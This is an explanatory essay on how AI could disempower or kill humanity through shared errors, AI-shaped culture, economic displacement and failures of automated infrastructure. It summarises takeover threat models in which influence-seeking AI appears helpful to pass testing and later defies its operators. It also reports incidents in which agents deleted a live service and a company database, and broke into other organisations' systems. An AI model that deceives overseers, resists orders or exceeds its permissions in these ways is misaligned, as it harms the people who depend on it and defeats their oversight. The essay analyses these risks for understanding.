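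Many people distrust AI, which should leave some of them ready to object. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake often stopped using it, even when it still outperformed them. When Shaw and Nave gave 485 people a chatbot to use on puzzles, 170 of them used it once or not at all, and wrong advice did those 170 no clear harm. A society may need only a few such people to spot a shared error. But their numbers could shrink if AI makes fewer visible mistakes, and those who remained would still have to persuade everyone else.

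Good advice also improves decisions, as the chatbot's right answers did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. People already relied on doctors, newspapers and priests before AI existed, and those sources were often wrong. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held, and that the effect lasted at least two months. If AI is right more often than the sources it replaces, deferring to it will prevent many ordinary mistakes and perhaps some disasters. This is a strong objection to the idea that deference is bad in general, but a weaker one to the fear of a single shared error, because making fewer mistakes on average doesn't rule out a very large one.

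### Ideas that no longer need people

AI could also change which ideas survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) compares beliefs, customs and art to living things that spread or die out. Until now, ideas have needed people to pass them on, so they tended to spread if they helped those people and disappear if they ruined them. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members are celibate, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a handful today. This limit has never been strict, since ideologies have led people to commit murder and genocide, but a belief that killed everyone who held it could not have kept spreading.

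The limit weakens if AI systems can create ideas, choose between them and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A model from a different company, Meta's Llama 3.1, could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, but the example shows how a pattern of behaviour can spread partly because AI models can easily reproduce it.

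AI could also speed up cultural change. It could produce many versions of a conspiracy theory, find the one that best held people's attention, and improve it. People took years to learn to recognise spam email, and they might have much less time to do the same for each new kind of manipulation.

People might lose influence over culture while enjoying it more than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences, but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. They call this relative disempowerment, because people may be well off but their share of influence has shrunk.

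*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that this loss would be unusually hard to notice. People know when they can't find work, but culture shapes what they want, so a change in culture may feel like a change of mind. This is plausible but hard to test. If even contentment is taken as a sign that AI has captured people's culture, almost nothing could count against the claim. Even without AI, many generations have adopted values that would have shocked their grandparents. Sahoo proposes an index of how much culture people still make, select and discuss with each other. It would measure how much AI had taken over, but not whether this had left people worse off.

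### How lost judgement could end in extinction

A shared error could kill everyone only if it affected the whole world and the damage became obvious too late to undo. Most errors aren't like that. A bad medicine makes people ill, doctors notice, and communities that never took it survive. The most dangerous errors would damage the environment we need to survive. Suppose that every AI system recommended the same chemical treatment to cool the planet, and governments used it for decades before finding out that it made soil and sea unable to support life. RAND judged that making the planet uninhabitable would take a deliberate effort, and in this case governments would be making that effort without intending the result.

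People have made milder errors of this kind without AI. From about 1930, manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators because they seemed safe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. Two people could start this change by questioning the common belief, but only because others were willing to check their work and take it seriously. If everyone had asked an AI system that made the same mistake, they might have dismissed the warning. But a better AI system might have found the problem in 1930.

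An ideology hostile to humanity could end the species if it led people to stop having children. It would have to take hold in every community and last for centuries, since any group that resisted would keep growing. The effects of persuasion faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which gives some reason to doubt that this would work. AI systems might instead act on the ideology themselves, for example by neglecting the farms and hospitals they ran. They would need to control these first, and the result might look more like a takeover than a quiet decline. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI raises the limit on how much harm an ideology could do, but they don't claim that an ideology would kill everyone. Their case for extinction depends mainly on people losing the resources they need to live.

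The old limit on harmful ideas would also hold as long as machines needed people to build and repair them, as Butler's did. An idea that killed those people would soon stop the machines that spread it, so it could outlive humanity only in an economy that no longer needed human workers.

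## Could the economy stop providing for people?

If the economy no longer needed human workers, people might no longer be able to get food. Most people buy food with money they or their relatives earn, and farms and shops supply it because they are paid. If machines did the work, people would need another source of income, such as shares, rents or a state benefit.

### Why the economy serves people now

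Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about gradual disempowerment on six claims. The first is that markets, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. The second is that these systems do so partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

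In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. So people do most of the producing and buying. A customer can get a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because she has wages to spend.

The third claim is that people lose both kinds of influence when AI replaces their labour and thought. Strikes achieve little when employers can manage without the strikers, as do boycotts by people who account for a tiny part of sales. Fourth, where the economy already rewards harm, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. A harmful industry that struggles to recruit could use AI workers. Fifth, losing influence in one system causes people to lose it in others. Finally, people could become unable to command resources, affect what happens,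 or perhaps even keep themselves alive.

The third claim is the most open to doubt. Rich countries already support millions of people whose labour nobody needs. Retired people, for example, receive pensions because they vote, because workers expect to grow old themselves, and because younger people care about their parents. But workers pay for those pensions and want the system to continue, so we can't tell from this example what would happen if nobody's work was needed.

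### Why companies would replace people

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures to adopt AI. One is competition. Suppose an insurance company employs 500 people to assess claims. If a competitor uses AI to decide claims, pays its customers within minutes and charges less, the company has to do the same or lose business. Another pressure is that AI is easier to expand than a human workforce. A new assessor needs years of training, while the company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night.

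Regulation adds to the pressure, because the company has to follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for its staff, while few comparable rules or costs apply to software. Expectations can also speed up the change before AI is good enough to do the job. Students who think AI will soon assess claims choose another career, and the company stops paying for training. It then has fewer good assessors, which gives it another reason to buy the AI.

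Managers may later find it hard to stop following an AI's advice. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plunge, because the AI had the better business strategy.

Earlier machines created similar pressures but did not end human work. Following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues argue that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know what to calculate. If AI can do both, people have nothing more complex to move on to. This argument is convincing only if AI can do nearly everything, including physical work, which would require robots. Otherwise, people could still earn a living by repairing pipes and caring for the sick.

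### From a smaller share to too little food

Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to look like an economic boom. People might live comfortably on investments or a universal basic income while most output went into vast computing centres that served no human purpose. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looked rich.

The economy could stop providing for people if AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, as robot industries do in the free market Moravec describes, or if companies stop maintaining the supply chains that people need. People might also find financial markets too fast and complicated to take part in. Entertainment could be almost free because AI would make thinking cheap, but AI could not make more land, so people might have unlimited films and companionship and still be unable to afford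 food.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that extinction is plausible, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish and the loss of influence would be global and permanent. But they don't calculate how long it would take for people to run out of food. Chin (2025) says in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that discussions of extinction from AI generally lack step-by-step accounts of how it would happen.

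A simple example shows how people could lose access to land while their incomes rose. Suppose the amount of land is fixed, and people account for 90 per cent of spending on it and the AI sector for 10 per cent. People's income grows by 1 per cent a year and the AI sector's by 20 per cent, and each keeps spending the same fraction of its income on land. After t years, people's share of the land is

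0.9 × 1.01ᵗ ÷ (0.9 × 1.01ᵗ + 0.1 × 1.2ᵗ).

| Years | People's income | Price of land | People's share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 20 | 1.22 | 4.9 | 22% |
| 25 | 1.28 | 10.7 | 11% |
| 40 | 1.49 | 148 | 0.9% |

People's share falls to 10 per cent after about 25 and a half years, although their income has risen by more than a quarter. The price of land has risen much faster than their income, so their share shrinks without anyone taking anything from them by force.

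Even then, most people could eat. The world has roughly 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, and a hectare of good maize provides enough calories for about 40 people. A tenth of the cropland could feed over six billion, if all of it were that productive and people shared the food equally and lived mainly on maize. After 40 years, people's share of the cropland would feed fewer than 600 million. After about 108 years, it would feed fewer than 5,000, the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for extinction. By then the AI sector's income would have grown more than 300 million times over, which is hard to take seriously as a forecast. In this example, mass hunger within a lifetime looks possible, but extinction is much harder to reach.

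The result also depends on who owns the land. If people own it, the AI sector has to pay them for it, and their income grows much faster than 1 per cent a year. The example therefore holds only if AI companies already own most of the land, or if a few people own it and keep the proceeds. Human landowners could also keep their land and grow their own food. AI companies might not want farmland, since computing centres can be built in deserts.

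People have starved because of high prices before. In 1943 a famine in Bengal killed about three million people. The economist Amartya Sen later argued that Bengal had more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine, but wartime spending had pushed the price of rice beyond what farm labourers could pay. Some scholars think the harvest was worse than Sen believed. If he was right, millions of people can starve in a market economy even when there is enough food. But many people who grew their own rice survived, as landowners might in an economy run by AI.

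### How one loss leads to another

Governments could tax the AI sector and give people the money. In the land example, a 10 per cent tax would keep people's share of spending on land at 10 per cent or more, however fast the AI sector grew. So for most people to starve, governments would have to fail to collect even a modest tax.

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why people might lose political influence too. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby politicians and sway public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. A culture shaped by AI might make people less inclined to object. And a government that lives on taxes from AI companies no longer depends on its people in the same way. Redistribution would then solve the economic problem by making people depend on state benefits just as they were losing influence over the government.

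This is a good reason not to assume that governments will always step in. But the same connections can help people. Voters who lose their jobs can still vote, and could demand the tax while governments still needed their support. If they got it early, they might use the money to protect their influence. Kulveit and colleagues show that losses could reinforce each other, but they don't show that the losses would outpace people's attempts to reverse them.

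*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to estimate how quickly people could lose control, using a computer simulation. In it, governments keep directing money and experts to visible crises, lose the staff who deal with slower problems, and hand more decisions to AI. Within 15 to 20 years, people can no longer take back control. Adding both procedures for challenging AI decisions and rules that reserve some attention for important problems delays this to 25 to 35 years. These figures depend on the equations Sahoo chose, so they aren't forecasts, and the simulation ends with people powerless but still alive.

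### Getting only what can be measured

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a related kind of slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as getting someone to vote for a candidate, but badly for goals such as helping that person work out which candidate would make society better. Machine learning greatly speeds up trial and error, so Christiano expects society to get much better at achieving goals that are quick to measure, but not much better at achieving those that aren't.

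The measures would then stop tracking what people care about. Police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Companies might raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their AI advisers would learn to make them feel influential rather than help them gain influence. At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would be too complicated for them to correct, so they would need AI to correct it, and they would judge that AI by another measure. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

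Optimising for a stand-in measure has caused mass death before. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials won approval by reporting huge harvests that didn't exist. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Hiding a famine from the rest of the world for a century would be much harder than exaggerating a harvest, but if people relied on AI for all their information about the world, they might not find out in time.

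Christiano does not claim that this slow failure would kill everyone. In the discussion under the post, he says that people can probably build systems that avoid killing anyone, even if those systems pursue the wrong goals in subtler ways. He thinks AI would kill everyone only if it came to seek influence for its own sake, as described in the second part of the post. He expects a robot takeover to follow in that case, perhaps within about a year. In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that the gentle wording had led a journalist to miss the robot armies. He also doubts that the slow stage would last. He argues that people would use AI to correct the problem if it was still fairly well aligned, and that if they had lost the power to correct it, they would soon lose nearly all control. So if this failure did end in extinction, it would probably be through a robot takeover,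 which would not count as extinction without a war.

### Competition that nobody controls

Andrew Critch describes a more direct route to extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which contains an earlier version of the Production Web. "Multipolar" means there are many powerful AI systems rather than one. Critch tells several versions of the story, changing who does what. In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another, their engineers. In a third, regulators demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the others have to follow or lose importance. By the time people want to shut the companies down, doing so would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them for survival.

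Each version ends with people dying as the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Competition to produce more could lead to this result whichever company automated first. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, so it hardly matters who is in front. Shutting down or correcting one company would not be enough, because others would take its place. Critch therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safer.

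One objection is that an automated company aligned with its owners could compete just as well. It would trade with the other companies and work just as efficiently, but use its profits to benefit its shareholders, who presumably want the air to stay breathable. Critch's companies act differently because their software learned goals that nobody fully understands. His story therefore depends on both badly aligned AI and strong competition. Aligned companies could still damage the environment, as companies do now, but their owners would have a reason to support limits that applied to everyone.

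Production might also make the planet physically uninhabitable. Running out of oxygen looks unlikely, since burning all the world's fossil fuels would use up only a few per cent of it. Heat could be a bigger problem. People now use energy at a rate of about 19 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. If energy use grew by 20 per cent a year, as the AI sector's income does in the land example, then after 25 years this heat alone would warm the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. After 40 years, the heat would equal almost a quarter of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and probably nobody could survive anywhere.

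This calculation offers a plausible explanation of how everyone could die in Critch's ending, including people who never took part in the economy. But it assumes that energy use grows as fast as income for four decades. Solar power would add less heat, because much of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the ground anyway. The companies might also move into space, and they would have a reason to limit the heat because machines need cooling too. Most importantly, the planet would become dangerously hot years before it became uninhabitable, so extinction would require that people see the danger and still be unable to stop the companies.

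### Could people live on what they own?

People might not need wages if they owned the machines. Humanity would then be like a landlord living on rents, and could become very rich without doing anything useful. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge accepts that this is possible and may be close to the best outcome people can hope for. But he doesn't think it will happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people own all the capital at the start.

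Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the opposite argument, that people would keep whatever share they started with. If everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone earns the same return, so all fortunes grow at the same rate. In the land example, people would then still account for 90 per cent of the spending after any number of years.

But people have to live on some of their returns, while an automated company can reinvest everything. Suppose both earn 20 per cent a year and people spend a fifth of their return, so their wealth grows by 16 per cent. Their share would still fall from 90 to 10 per cent, but over about 130 years instead of 25. Ownership would give people much more time to respond, and they would be enormously rich during that time.

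Owners may also fall behind faster than this, as Britain's landowners did. In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the land in Britain. Cheap grain from abroad then roughly halved the price of wheat, industry created new fortunes, and many of the old families had to sell. They had owned the most important asset of an earlier economy. People who own houses, farms and ordinary companies could be in a similar position when AI takes over, although most of the British families did not starve.

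The poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of its wealth, so without redistribution billions of people would depend on the generosity of others. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI could make inequality so extreme that the world would need a global tax on capital. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to assume that AI will dominate everything while property law stays the same. If he is right, extreme inequality may never arise, but people also can't count on owning shares to protect them.

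Owners also need to control what they own. Shareholders can normally dismiss managers and change a company's purpose, and they would have good reason to do so if the company was starving them. These powers should protect them as long as they understand what the company does and can find other managers. They may not be enough if AI systems make decisions too quickly for anyone to supervise, or if every possible replacement is an AI system with the same faults. Kulveit and colleagues add that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, in which case no shareholder could intervene.

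### Would people still earn wages?

Comparative advantage gives economists a well-known reason to think that people could still find work. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as each concentrates on the goods it gives up least to produce. The same reasoning applies to people and machines.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or answer 50 letters in an hour, and a person can write one report or answer five letters. The AI is better at both, but if the person spends an hour on letters, she saves the AI six minutes, in which it can write ten more reports. An employer with limited AI time should therefore be willing to pay her.

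Suppose an AI can do in six minutes what a worker does in an hour. How much she earns then depends on the price of AI time. If an hour of it costs $200, six minutes cost $20, so her employer could pay her almost $20 an hour. If it costs $1, he won't pay her more than 10 cents an hour. Comparative advantage means she can still find work, but it doesn't guarantee that she can live on the pay.

In 2024 the economics writer Noah Smith used this argument to predict that people could still have plenty of well-paid jobs, because computing power would remain scarce. That is plausible while AI companies can't build computing centres fast enough to meet demand. It becomes less plausible if computing gets much cheaper, or if AI and people compete for scarce energy or land. Some people might still earn wages because customers prefer a human nurse, priest or footballer, but those customers would need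 an income too.

### What the jobs figures show

So far, AI hasn't caused general unemployment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen in August 2025, found that overall employment in the United States was still growing, and their update of August 2026 reported no widespread displacement of workers. But the first study also found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs, and the update put it 19 per cent below that of their peers. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported in 2025 that chatbots had changed the average earnings and hours of workers in exposed jobs by no more than a per cent or two, if at all.

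The gap among young Americans is what we would expect if companies were using AI instead of hiring beginners. It could also have other causes, such as technology companies cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. If AI is the cause, the damage may grow, because people who never get a first job don't become experienced workers.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of labour's share of output, which covers businesses outside farming, is less reassuring than the steady 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues cite. It fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But most of the decline since 2000 came before 2015, too early for chatbots to have caused it.

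These figures are evidence against the claim that AI has already pushed most people out of the economy, but they are much less useful for predicting what will happen once AI can do most jobs. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by Korinek and Donghyun Suh's work, in which AI takes over more and more tasks. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. In such a world, wages and employment would look healthy until quite late.

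Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, more than in 1900, although cars were already common. By 1960 it had about three million. Counting them in 1915 would have given little warning of this decline. Unlike people, horses couldn't vote, own property or learn a new trade, so their decline doesn't mean the same will happen to us.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Neither measure would show directly whether people were about to go hungry. Comparing wages and benefits with the prices of food, land, water and electricity would help, especially where AI companies are buying the same resources. If those prices rose much faster than ordinary incomes for many years, people could be growing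 less able to buy what they need to survive, even if almost everyone still had a job.

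## Could a failure of automated control systems be fatal?

Even people with plenty of money would go hungry if the systems that deliver electricity, water and food stopped working. Software already helps to run these systems and process payments, and AI may take over much more of the work. The AI could then break down, stopping the pumps and power stations it controls, or it could keep running but no longer respond to its operators.

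A breakdown of an automated water system would kill people sooner than an AI that ran the system but ignored its operators, because nobody can live more than a few days without water. Such an AI might go on supplying water for years and harm nobody. But people could not correct it if it began to do something dangerous, and they might not be able to replace it.

### Why backups fail together

Engineers protect important systems with backups. Suppose a water company has three control computers, any of which can run the pumps alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail in the same year is

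0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion. They would be out of action at the same moment even more rarely, since the company would normally repair one before the next failed.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of failures have a cause that disables all three computers, such as a faulty update. The chance of losing all three in a year is then about

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000, which is 50,000 times as high. This is a common-cause failure. Engineers who design industrial safety systems usually assume that between 1 and 10 per cent of failures have a shared cause.

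| What the company has | Chance of losing all control in a year |
|---|---|
| Three computers, unrelated failures | 1 in a billion |
| Three computers, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 20,000 |
| Four computers, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 20,000 |
| Three computers, 50% of failures shared | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two computers, 5% of failures shared, and one unrelated backup | 1 in 20 million |

Adding a fourth computer would make almost no difference, because the faulty update would disable it too. Replacing one computer with something quite different, such as staff who can open the valves by hand, makes a total failure about a thousand times less likely. That protection disappears if the staff have forgotten how to open them. If all three computers ran the same AI model, they might share far more than 5 per cent of their failures.

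In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Suppose three power lines each carry 80 megawatts and can carry at most 100. If one fails, the other two have to carry 120 each, so they fail as well. If each had been carrying 60, the remaining two would have carried 90 each and kept working. A network close to its limit can therefore work normally until a single fault makes it collapse.

The length of a cascade depends heavily on how closely the parts are linked. If each failure causes r others on average, and r is less than 1, one fault leads to

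1 ÷ (1 − r)

failures in total. That makes two failures if r is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. Once r passes 1, the failures can spread until nothing is left to fail.

A fault in something that every power grid used could black out the world, whereas a cascade of overloaded lines could not, because no power line connects Europe with America or Australia. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions depend on the same AI models or infrastructure, their failures may no longer stay isolated.

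### Outages so far

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, according to US regulators, an investment firm used a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of contracts tied to American share prices. The program sold faster when trading was busier, whatever the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth, which made trading busier still. The contracts' price fell, and the panic spread to ordinary shares. An automatic five-second pause on one exchange stopped the contracts' price from falling further, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

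On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. The computers crashed, restarted, loaded the update again and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Spare computers could not take over if they had received the same update.

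The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade. The voltage on the grid rose too high and power plants disconnected to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage higher still. Engineers restarted the grid using hydroelectric plants and electricity imported from France and Morocco. News reports linked several deaths to the blackout, including some caused by fumes from a generator.

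AI has not caused any failure on that scale. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. The list includes a Microsoft outage in November that affected police departments, governments and OpenAI. AI companies rely on the large cloud providers, so an outage could also disable the AI that engineers would use to fix it.

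AI did play a part in some smaller outages. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report about an outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. Engineers let an AI coding tool change a live service without a second person's approval, and it chose to delete and rebuild the service's environment. Amazon says the cause was user error, because an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that any tool could have caused the same problem. Both accounts could be true. Amazon now requires a second person to review such changes.

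In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the customer database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car rental firms. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the agent had run into a login problem during a routine task and deleted the data to fix it. The latest backups were stored in the same place, so they were deleted too. This was a small common-cause failure. The company's founder, who is the source of these details, said he hadn't known such a failure was possible.

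| Failure | Scale | Recovery | Did AI cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About $1 trillion of share value | Most prices within about 20 minutes | No; trading programs followed fixed rules |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million computers | About ten days for 99% of them | No; an ordinary programming mistake |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Nearly 60 million people | About 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | No |
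| Amazon, December 2025 | One service in one of two regions in mainland China | 13 hours | An AI tool made the change; Amazon blames permissions |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | One company and its customers | Over 30 hours, with three months of bookings lost | Yes, though the storage of the backups made it worse |

IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* gives the figure of 30 hours for PocketOS.

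People recovered from all these failures because something outside the failed system still worked. Spain had neighbours with electricity, and CrowdStrike's customers had technicians who could delete a file by hand. PocketOS had an old copy of its data. A failure that lasted for years would have to disable the means of repair as well, and none of these came close to that.

### If a governing AI broke down

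Turchin and Denkenberger consider the extreme case, in which a single AI governs the world and then malfunctions or halts. Everything it controlled might stop too, including critical infrastructure and its defences against other AIs. Some machines might be more dangerous if they kept running, such as military drones, which could start a war without central control.

Turchin and Denkenberger list many possible causes:

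- A stray particle could change a single digit in the computer memory that holds the AI's goals.
- An AI that rewrote its own code might add a bug with each new version, or lose control of its surroundings while it restarted.
- A mistake by the original programmers might have no effect until decades later.
- Part of the program might copy itself until it crippled the rest. They say this happened to Eurisko, an early self-improving program.
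- The AI might find a way to record success without doing any work, and then do nothing else.
- It might simply finish the task it was built for, or conclude that no goal can be justified, and stop.

Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that nobody could predict whether a governing AI would halt. They cite Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. But engineers may still be able to show that a particular program will keep running, and the proof gives no reason to think that a halt is likely. Turchin and Denkenberger argue more convincingly that a very large system is too complex to test fully, because it can be in so many states.

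Engineers already guard against frozen computers with a timer that restarts the machine if it stops responding. Turchin and Denkenberger hope that a very capable AI would have something similar, such as a "safe mode". But a restart does not always help, as CrowdStrike's customers found when many of their computers kept crashing on restart. A less centralised design would cope better with bugs, but Turchin and Denkenberger think it might also make war between AIs more likely.

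They think a halt at this late stage is unlikely. In most versions of their scenario, people have already lost control because the AI took over the world before it broke down. A country could face a smaller version of the same problem without any takeover if it let one AI system run its electricity, water and food supply. Giving the system more jobs would mean that more services stopped at once if it failed.

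### If automated systems stopped obeying

The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how people could lose both the services that AI provides and control of the AI. Training tries a vast number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some of the resulting systems might pursue influence for its own sake. Because companies give more work to systems that perform well, these systems would score well too.

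Testing might not remove influence-seeking systems. If people trusted whichever systems seemed helpful and straightforward, seeming so would be the best way for a system to gain influence. People might use other AI systems to look for influence-seeking, but those systems could be seeking influence too. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for hope, he says, is that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

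At first, influence-seeking systems would do useful work. Occasionally one would fail openly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People would deal with these small failures, perhaps so well that no medium-sized failure ever occurred to warn them. Meanwhile, people would come to depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. From then on, the systems would gain more by securing control of the aftermath of such a failure than by continuing to do their jobs.

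Christiano expects the failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would encounter conditions unlike any they had trained on and behave badly. Their behavior would make conditions less familiar for other systems, which would fail in turn, and frightened people would add mistakes of their own. People could start to rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one they would still face influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to remove.

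He also describes a version with no visible disaster. Military leaders give an order, and nothing happens. They turn to the police or the civil service, but those also depend on automated systems and don't respond either. By then it may be too late to regain control.

The cascade in Christiano's account requires only that automated systems work badly in unfamiliar conditions, as many do. Whether it would be permanent depends on whether the systems seek influence, and there is much less evidence that they would. If they did, the result would be close to the robot takeover Christiano expects from influence-seeking systems. Otherwise, people would face a terrible breakdown, but the machines would be malfunctioning rather than working against them. An outage like CrowdStrike's therefore makes the breakdown more believable but is almost no evidence about whether it would be permanent.

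Another difficulty is that many systems would have to defy their operators at about the same time, because one that did so too early would give people the warning they needed. The systems might manage this without communicating if a disaster that all of them could detect served as the signal.

A system could also reject an order by mistake. A 2016 article in The Conversation describes a hypothetical AI in charge of American nuclear weapons that mistakes a reactor accident and a power cut for a Soviet attack. The president tells it to stand down, but his voice is shaking, so the AI infers that someone is forcing him to say it. The story ends with a missile launch, but an AI that ran a power grid could make a similar mistake by treating a genuine shutdown order as a cyberattack.

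In 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things their operators had not authorised, as Hof reported in *More agents go rogue* (2026). In the most serious cases, which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed themselves, agents got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had probably carried out one of these break-ins. The incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions and that their operators may be slow to notice, but not that agents could disable a country's infrastructure or keep going once a company had found them and cut them off.

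### How much food would be left?

A worldwide loss of electricity would be the deadliest of these breakdowns, because water supply, fuel, transport and fertiliser production all depend on electricity. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how such a loss would affect harvests. It considers outages caused by solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions, cyberattacks and extremely deadly pandemics, not AI, but the effect on harvests would be much the same whatever cut off the electricity.

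The researchers studied maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat. They built a statistical model of how yields around the world depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. Then they removed the inputs that depend on electricity or industry. In the scenario's first year, farmers still have diesel for their tractors and roughly a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides. After that they have none of these and use cattle to pull their ploughs.

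| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Yields fall most in the regions that farm most intensively. In later years they fall by nearly half in North America and by up to three-quarters in parts of Central Europe. In Africa, where many farmers use little fertiliser or machinery, the average loss is about 26 per cent.

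The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, also gives up to 48 per cent on its page *catastrophic risks to food*. This is probably not an independent estimate, since ALLFED's researchers worked on the study.

Losing half the harvest need not mean losing half the food, because people don't eat everything they grow. In 2013 Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated that of every 100 calories in the world's crops, people eat 55 directly and feed 36 to animals, while the rest go into fuel and other products. Only about 12 per cent of the calories in animal feed come back as meat, milk and eggs. So people get

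55 + 0.12 × 36 ≈ 59

calories out of every 100. If every crop yielded 48 per cent less and people ate all of it themselves, they would get 52, only about 12 per cent less than now. Moersdorf and colleagues likewise assume that people would slaughter most of their livestock and eat a mostly vegan diet.

This calculation is too optimistic in some ways. People would have to save some of the crop as seed, and some would rot. The yield estimates may also be too high, because the researchers had no suitable data on improved seed varieties, which farmers might find hard to replace. The model is also rough. For example, it implies that rice grows better without pesticides. Most importantly, the researchers assume that some transport still works, so supplies can reach farmers and food can reach everyone else.

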